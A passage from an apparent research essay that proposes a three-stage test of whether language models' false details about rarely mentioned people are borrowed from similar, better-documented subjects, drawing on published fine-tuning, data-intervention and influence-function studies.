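Kaplan and colleagues tested this to some extent. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as partly known if the model got it right only some of the time. After fine-tuning on new facts, accuracy fell by 21 points on partly known facts, from about 64% to 43%, and by 13 points on well-known facts. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it fell by 18 to 19 points on partly known facts and 11 to 12 on well-known ones.

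In the small model, the new facts explain only part of this difference. When the researchers fine-tuned it only on facts it knew well, accuracy on partly known facts still fell to about 60%, so the new facts account for about 17 of the 21 points. On well-known facts, accuracy was 95% without the new facts and 80% with them, a drop of about 15 points. The gap between the two groups is clearer in relative terms, since adding new facts eliminated more than a quarter of the model's right answers on partly known facts and less than a sixth on well-known ones.

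The pattern doesn't hold for the weakest facts, which the model never gave as its first choice in any of the 20 attempts. Its accuracy on these fell from 15% to 17% at the start to about 14% after training on new facts, but to 4% or 5% after training on well-known facts alone, so the well-known facts did more harm. The forgetting formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the right answer starts out ranked first. If a wrong answer ranks first, a random disturbance may move the right one up to the top or further down. Many facts about rare subjects could be in this position, and the formula gives no reason to expect similar subjects to increase errors on them.

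A partly known fact may not be about a rare subject. Kaplan and colleagues sorted facts by how reliably the model answered, without counting how often the training text mentioned each place. A model can answer unreliably about a famous place if the question is unusual. It can also answer reliably about an obscure place when the country can be guessed from the place's name. Extending the findings from partly known facts to rare subjects is therefore still an inference, though a reasonable one.

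The timing also differs from pretraining. In these experiments the model learns the old facts first, then doesn't see them again while the new ones disturb them. The difference in training format may matter less. Dang and colleagues repeated their experiment with continued pretraining, in which the model predicts every word of the text, including the questions. The damage was mild under the original settings: accuracy on birth years was 65.5% with familiar people and 56.0% with unfamiliar ones. When they updated the parameters after every sequence instead of every sixteen, the figures were 41.9% and 1.9%. With the original settings and ten times as much data, they were 81.7% and 13.0%. The number of updates seems to matter more than whether the training counts as fine-tuning.

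In ordinary pretraining, a model sees text about famous and obscure botanists in mixed order. If text about other places disturbs what it has learned about Milan, another page about Milan will soon correct it. A page about Hollema may not come again for millions of documents, so the facts about her would have longer to deteriorate. But the model may be able to recover them without seeing them again. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, training on a final batch of familiar people restored facts that the batch did not contain, so text about other botanists could in principle either help or hinder a model's recall of Hollema's university.

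## A test that could separate the accounts

To learn whether a false detail such as "Leiden" in Geertje Hollema's biography comes from another botanist, researchers would have to trace false details to likely donors and then change the text a model is given about those donors. The three-stage test proposed here borrows methods from several published studies, none of which ran the whole test.

### Stage one: neighbours against controls

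The test needs a model whose training text is public. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases and found that 14 gave enough information for others to replicate the training data. One of these is Olmo 3, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links to the training data for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another model whose training datasets are all open to download.

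The test should use a base model, which has had no post-training. Atmakuru and Goyal found, in Olmo-3-7B-Think and other models, that post-training can teach a model false statements it generated itself. A detail learned that way doesn't come from another subject in the pretraining text. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the prompt would be the opening of a biography that makes clear which Hollema it is about.

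The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose subjects that the training text mentions only a few times and whose true details are on record.
2. For each subject, list the five most similar subjects that are better documented. These are its neighbours. Fix the list before looking at any answers.
3. For each neighbour, pick a control: a less similar subject of the same broad kind that the text mentions about as often and whose attributes are about as common.
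4. Let the model write about each subject, and collect 1,000 false details.
5. Count the details that are true of at least one neighbour, and the details that are true of at least one control.

Researchers have to list the possible donors before reading the model's answer, because anyone who looks for one afterward will almost always find a Dutch botanist who studied at Leiden. The controls must be other Dutch botanists. If they were Brazilian footballers, the donors would match "Leiden" more often than the controls even if the model had only guessed what is typical of Dutch botanists.

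The controls supply the chance rate, which *HALOGEN*'s search for package names lacked. A simple formula shows what to expect. If a share q of comparable subjects have a certain attribute, and there are k controls, then

chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With five controls, a university that 40% of comparable people attended will match at least one control 92% of the time, while an employer that 3% of them share will do so 14% of the time. If 100 of the false details are as common as that university and 900 are as common as that employer, we would expect 92 + 127 = 219 coincidental matches, or about 22%. The formula treats the controls as independent draws, so it works best as a check on the actual count.

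Now suppose that 30% of the 1,000 false details match a neighbour and 22% match a control. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0195

The gap of 8 percentage points is then about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. But the samples aren't independent, because both counts use the same details. A common answer like "Leiden" tends to match both groups, which makes the comparison more precise. If 150 details match both a neighbour and a control, the gap is 5.5 standard errors. Details from the same biography also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the comparison less precise. With four details per biography and a correlation of 0.2 between them, this effect alone would reduce the gap from four standard errors to about three.

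A clear gap can still mean a small effect. With these numbers, the formula used earlier for package names becomes d + (1 − d) × 0.22 = 0.30, so d, the share of false details that come from neighbours, is about 10%. About two-thirds of the matches with neighbours would be coincidences. The estimate also leaves out details that come from subjects outside the five neighbours.

Common details contribute little to the result. In the example, chance alone would match 92 of the 100 common details, so they can supply at most 8 of the 80 extra matches. Researchers should report rare and common details separately, and they could leave out the most common ones.

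### Stage two: one donor or several

A gap in stage one would show that false details tend to be true of similar subjects, but not that the model combines details from several subjects. The false details about Hollema might all come from one other woman.

Counting the biographies in which different details match different neighbours is not enough to show blending, because coincidence also produces many of these. In a set of 500 biographies with two false details each, a chance match rate of 22% per detail would make both details match in 4.8% of the biographies (0.22²), or about 24. With five neighbours, the two coincidental matches would be to different people four times out of five, so about 19 of the 24 would look like blends.

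The table shows how many biographies to expect under three assumptions, if every match points to exactly one neighbour and all five neighbours are equally likely. In the last two columns, 30% of all details match a neighbour, as in the stage-one example.

| Pattern in 500 biographies | All matches are coincidences | The model sometimes copies both details from one donor | The model sometimes borrows each detail separately |
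|---|---|---|---|
| The details match different neighbours | 19 | 17 | 36 |
| Both details match the same neighbour | 5 | 56 | 9 |

Mistaken identity would be easy to spot, since 56 is far more than 5. Blending would be harder to spot, because with 500 biographies the difference between 36 and 19 is only 2.3 standard errors, and a researcher could easily miss a real effect. Reaching four standard errors would take about 1,500 biographies.

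This stage should compare each biography with the complete lives of real people as controls, because facts about a person are often linked. Someone who studied at Leiden, for example, is more likely to have worked at the botanical garden there, so a model that guesses typical combinations will often produce two details that fit the same person. Shuffling universities and employers separately would break these links and make the estimated rate of chance matches too low.

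### Stage three: changing the donor's facts

Matching can't show what caused an answer. A defender of the typical-guess account could always say that the model had guessed what is typical of a narrower group, such as botanists from the north of the country, and that the neighbours belong to that group. To answer this, researchers would have to train small models on different versions of the same text:

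- In the original version, the donor studied at Leiden.
- In the altered version, every statement about her education says Wageningen, which few people in the text attended. Someone unlike Hollema moves from Wageningen to Leiden, so both universities remain as common as before.
- In the version without the donor, unrelated text replaces every passage that mentions her.
- In a version without Hollema's own education, the donor's text is intact but nothing says that Hollema studied at Groningen.

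If the model borrowed "Leiden" from the donor, training on the altered text should make "Wageningen" more likely in Hollema's biography. No other account predicts that change. The last version, which leaves out Hollema's own education, helps test for failed recall. If a longer prompt brings out "Groningen" after training on the original text but not after training on the last version, the model had learned the fact from the original text rather than guessed it.

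Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a procedure for such experiments that needs less computation. They started from saved versions of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and repeated a short stretch of training after replacing the documents related to chosen facts. They kept the rest of the text the same and in the same order. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the effect was specific to the targeted facts.

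The researchers first replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Accuracy fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half. One possible reason they give is that the model also learned from text about other things it represents in a similar way. If so, text about these neighbours helped the model find right answers through the same sharing that, according to the blending account, causes wrong ones. In stage three, deleting only the sentences about the donor's education may therefore leave much of her influence in place.

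Removing all mentions of a subject takes out much more text, which may itself change the model. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this by deleting sentences at random while keeping every sentence that names one of the subjects or answers under study. If a change appears after removing the donor but not after random deletion, it is more likely to be due to her.

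Training is also noisy. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated exactly the same stretch of training, which they attributed to how the work is split across processors. They ran each version of their experiment on facts five times. Weakly learned details about rare subjects may vary even more between runs, so a difference between just two models' answers about Hollema would be very weak evidence.

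An answer may also draw on more than one neighbour. In the earlier example, three botanists together produced "Utrecht", and removing any one of them left the answer unchanged. Researchers should therefore alter one neighbour, then three, then all five, and record the probability of each answer as well as which is most likely.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came across something close to a stage-three result. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. The second model answered some questions correctly that the first got wrong. For example, a model trained without the Warsaw sentences could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers attribute this to interference between the possible answers.

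The effect may be common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by 3.2 points, a net loss of about 100 facts, but 261 facts went from right to wrong. If both figures are based on the same standard for a right answer, about 160 facts must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the researchers trained each model only once and put its text in a different order. Deleting sentences about Warsaw also made the word "Warsaw" rarer, so the typical-guess account predicts the improvement too. The altered version of the text therefore needs the swap between Leiden and Wageningen.

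### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts in their simplest forms. Real models could behave in all three ways, in which case each stage would estimate how often one of them occurs.

| Observation | Blending | Typical guess | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one: matches with neighbours and controls | More with neighbours | About equal | No prediction |
| Stage two: details that match different neighbours | More than among controls | About the same as among controls | No prediction |
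| Stage three: the donor's university changes | The wrong answer tends to change with it | No change | No reason to follow the donor |
| Stage three: the donor disappears from the text | The old wrong answer becomes less likely | Almost no change | The right answer stays hard to retrieve |
| Stage three: the subject's own fact disappears | The donor's detail remains or becomes more likely | No change | The right answer no longer appears even with a longer prompt |

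The failed-recall account predicts little because it does not explain where wrong answers come from. If "Groningen" appeared as soon as the donor was gone, the error would fit both blending and failed recall.

### Linking subjects to the training text

All three stages require researchers to find the passages that mention a subject, including those that use only part of its name. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) built a collection for this purpose from English Wikipedia. They identified mentions using hyperlinks, a program that matches names to Wikidata entries, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Each mention is labeled with the subject's Wikidata identifier, so a researcher can separate "Buffalo" the football team from the city.

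The collection has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million passages and more than 7 million subjects. It comes with 12 models trained on this text, ranging from 170 million to 1 billion parameters, and a record of the step at which each passage appeared in each model's training. A researcher could list every passage about Hollema and her neighbours, look up when each appeared in a model's training, and compare versions of the model saved before and after.

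Gottesman and colleagues compared their method with ordinary text searches on 1,000 subjects and had another language model judge the results. Their method found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of subjects, depending on the type of search. At least 97% of its results were correct, even in long lists. That figure dropped to 84% for a search that matched exact names, and to 27% for one that also accepted nicknames and ignored capital letters.

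The main drawback is that the LMEnt models are small. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, they answered at most 7.4% correctly overall, compared with 66% when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the text. They should therefore produce plenty of false details. But models that know very little may still be guessing typical answers, an early stage that Zucchet and colleagues observed, so a negative result wouldn't rule out blending in stronger models.

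Extending the full method to a larger model would take a lot of computing time. Labelling LMEnt's text took five days on eight high-end processors. The main collection linked for Olmo 3 is listed as 5.5 trillion tokens, about 1,500 times as much, so labelling it on the same equipment would take around 20 years. It would be more practical in stage one to search for the names first and label only the matching documents.

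OlmoTrace, a quicker tool from Olmo's developer, Ai2 (2025), finds training documents that contain the same text as a model's answer. It could help identify false details that a model copied from a false source. It is less suited to finding donors, because a passage about another botanist's education may share only the word "Leiden" with the answer.

### What influence functions estimate

Retraining a model for every possible donor would take far too long, so researchers might use influence functions to choose the most promising ones. An influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training example were missing and the model were trained again. In a common form, the influence of a training example z on an answer q is

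influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the penalty for a prediction, and ∇L is its gradient, a list of how much the penalty would change with each of the model's parameters. H describes how steeply the penalty curves around the current parameters. An example has a high influence if learning from it changes the parameters in much the same way as learning the answer would. For Hollema, a researcher would calculate each passage's influence on "Leiden" and subtract its influence on "Groningen", to find passages that push the model more towards the wrong answer than the right one.

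The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the penalty, but developers rarely train language models that far. H is also too large to calculate for these models, so researchers use approximations. Even an exact calculation would measure the effect of one example at a time, so it could miss the three Utrecht botanists completely. The effect of a single example also varies from one training run to the next.

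Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well three approximations work. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the text that supported a grammatical pattern or a fact. For facts that only the model trained on the full text had learned, they checked whether the supporting text was among the ten highest-scoring examples. In the best case, 86% of the top ten contained the right grammatical pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten in one collection and 26% in Wikipedia mentioned both halves of the fact.

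They then looked more closely at the Wikipedia results from one approximation. Of the top ten sentences, 66% mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Some of these were also among the 22% that were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think the fragments scored highly because their method gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

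These results make influence scores hard to interpret as evidence of donors. A sentence about a famous botanist who studied at Leiden and one about the weather in Leiden both mention one half of the false claim that Hollema studied there. Both might score highly just because they make the word "Leiden" more likely. Researchers could deal with this by comparing the scores of passages about the neighbours with those of passages about the controls, as in stage one. Sindlinger and colleagues studied right answers in small models, so it is also unclear how well the scores work for wrong answers. Researchers would still need stage three to confirm any suspected donor.

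### Similarity, popularity and missed mentions

The result of stage one depends on how researchers define similarity. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented place names are a reason to choose neighbours by representation. But the model's representation of Hollema may already contain the false belief that she studied at Leiden. In that case, her nearest neighbours would include many people from Leiden, even on a list fixed in advance, and the false detail would match them whatever its cause.

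A safer method is to compare written profiles that omit the attribute being tested. To find a donor for Hollema's university, researchers would compare nationality, profession and period but leave out education and any employers that would reveal it. They could make a separate list of people with similar names, since experiments by Dang and colleagues suggest that shared wording may matter more than shared meaning. Each extra list raises the chance of a false positive. With three independent lists and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, so the threshold for each list should be stricter.

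Popularity can also produce a misleading gap. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) hypothesises that a model comparing two things may favour the one that appears more often in its training text, regardless of the facts. If neighbours are more famous than controls, their details may turn up more often for the same reason. The study counts mentions in the training text up to each saved version of a model, which is a better measure than page views. In the training text for OLMo-2-13B, a few of the 215 countries and territories appear very often and most appear far less. If people follow the same pattern, the most famous neighbours will have few possible controls, and researchers may have to leave those neighbours out.

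Missed mentions can bias the test in either direction. If a search overlooks a page that wrongly says Hollema studied at Leiden, an error the model copied from that page will look like a fact borrowed from another person. If the search overlooks a fifth of the true facts about both neighbours and controls, the match rates in the example fall from 30% and 22% to about 24% and 18%, and the gap shrinks. The bias is worse if the search finds a larger share of the facts about one group than about the other.

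A sample of the training text is especially likely to miss rare subjects. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random 10% of the documents in OLMo 2's training text to estimate how often subjects appear. If five documents mention Hollema, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the sample contains none of them. The study leaves out subjects with a count of zero, because the program may have failed to recognise their names. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying how accuracy changes with frequency, but it would remove many of the rare subjects that matter most for this test.

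### From small models to large ones

Stage three is practical only for small models, which may not behave like large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten sets of text. They measured whether a change in training text that helped or harmed a small model did the same to the largest one. It generally did, even when the small model was trained with 1/175 of the computing power, and in some tests even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses.

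But the agreement was weaker for SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of questions and answers, than for the other four tests. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of task that matters here. On SQuAD, small and large models often disagreed about individual questions, which is a problem because a test of blending depends on individual answers. Khaddaj and colleagues also changed the whole training set, while stage three would change only the facts about one or a few people.

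Blending may also change with model size, since theory predicts that larger models have less interference from crowded storage but more overshadowing. In LMEnt, larger models learned more facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on rarer facts. Results for rare subjects might therefore be fairly stable between 170 million and 1 billion parameters but change in much larger models.

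Researchers could run stage three with models of several sizes trained on the same text to see whether the share of false details that follow the donor rises or falls with size. They could also run stage one on both the small models and Olmo 3. If neighbours matched more often than controls in the small models but not in Olmo 3, the small models' donors would be a poor guide to Olmo 3's errors. If neighbours matched more often in both, blending in Olmo 3 would be more plausible, but to confirm it researchers would still have to change the donor's facts and repeat at least part of Olmo 3's training.
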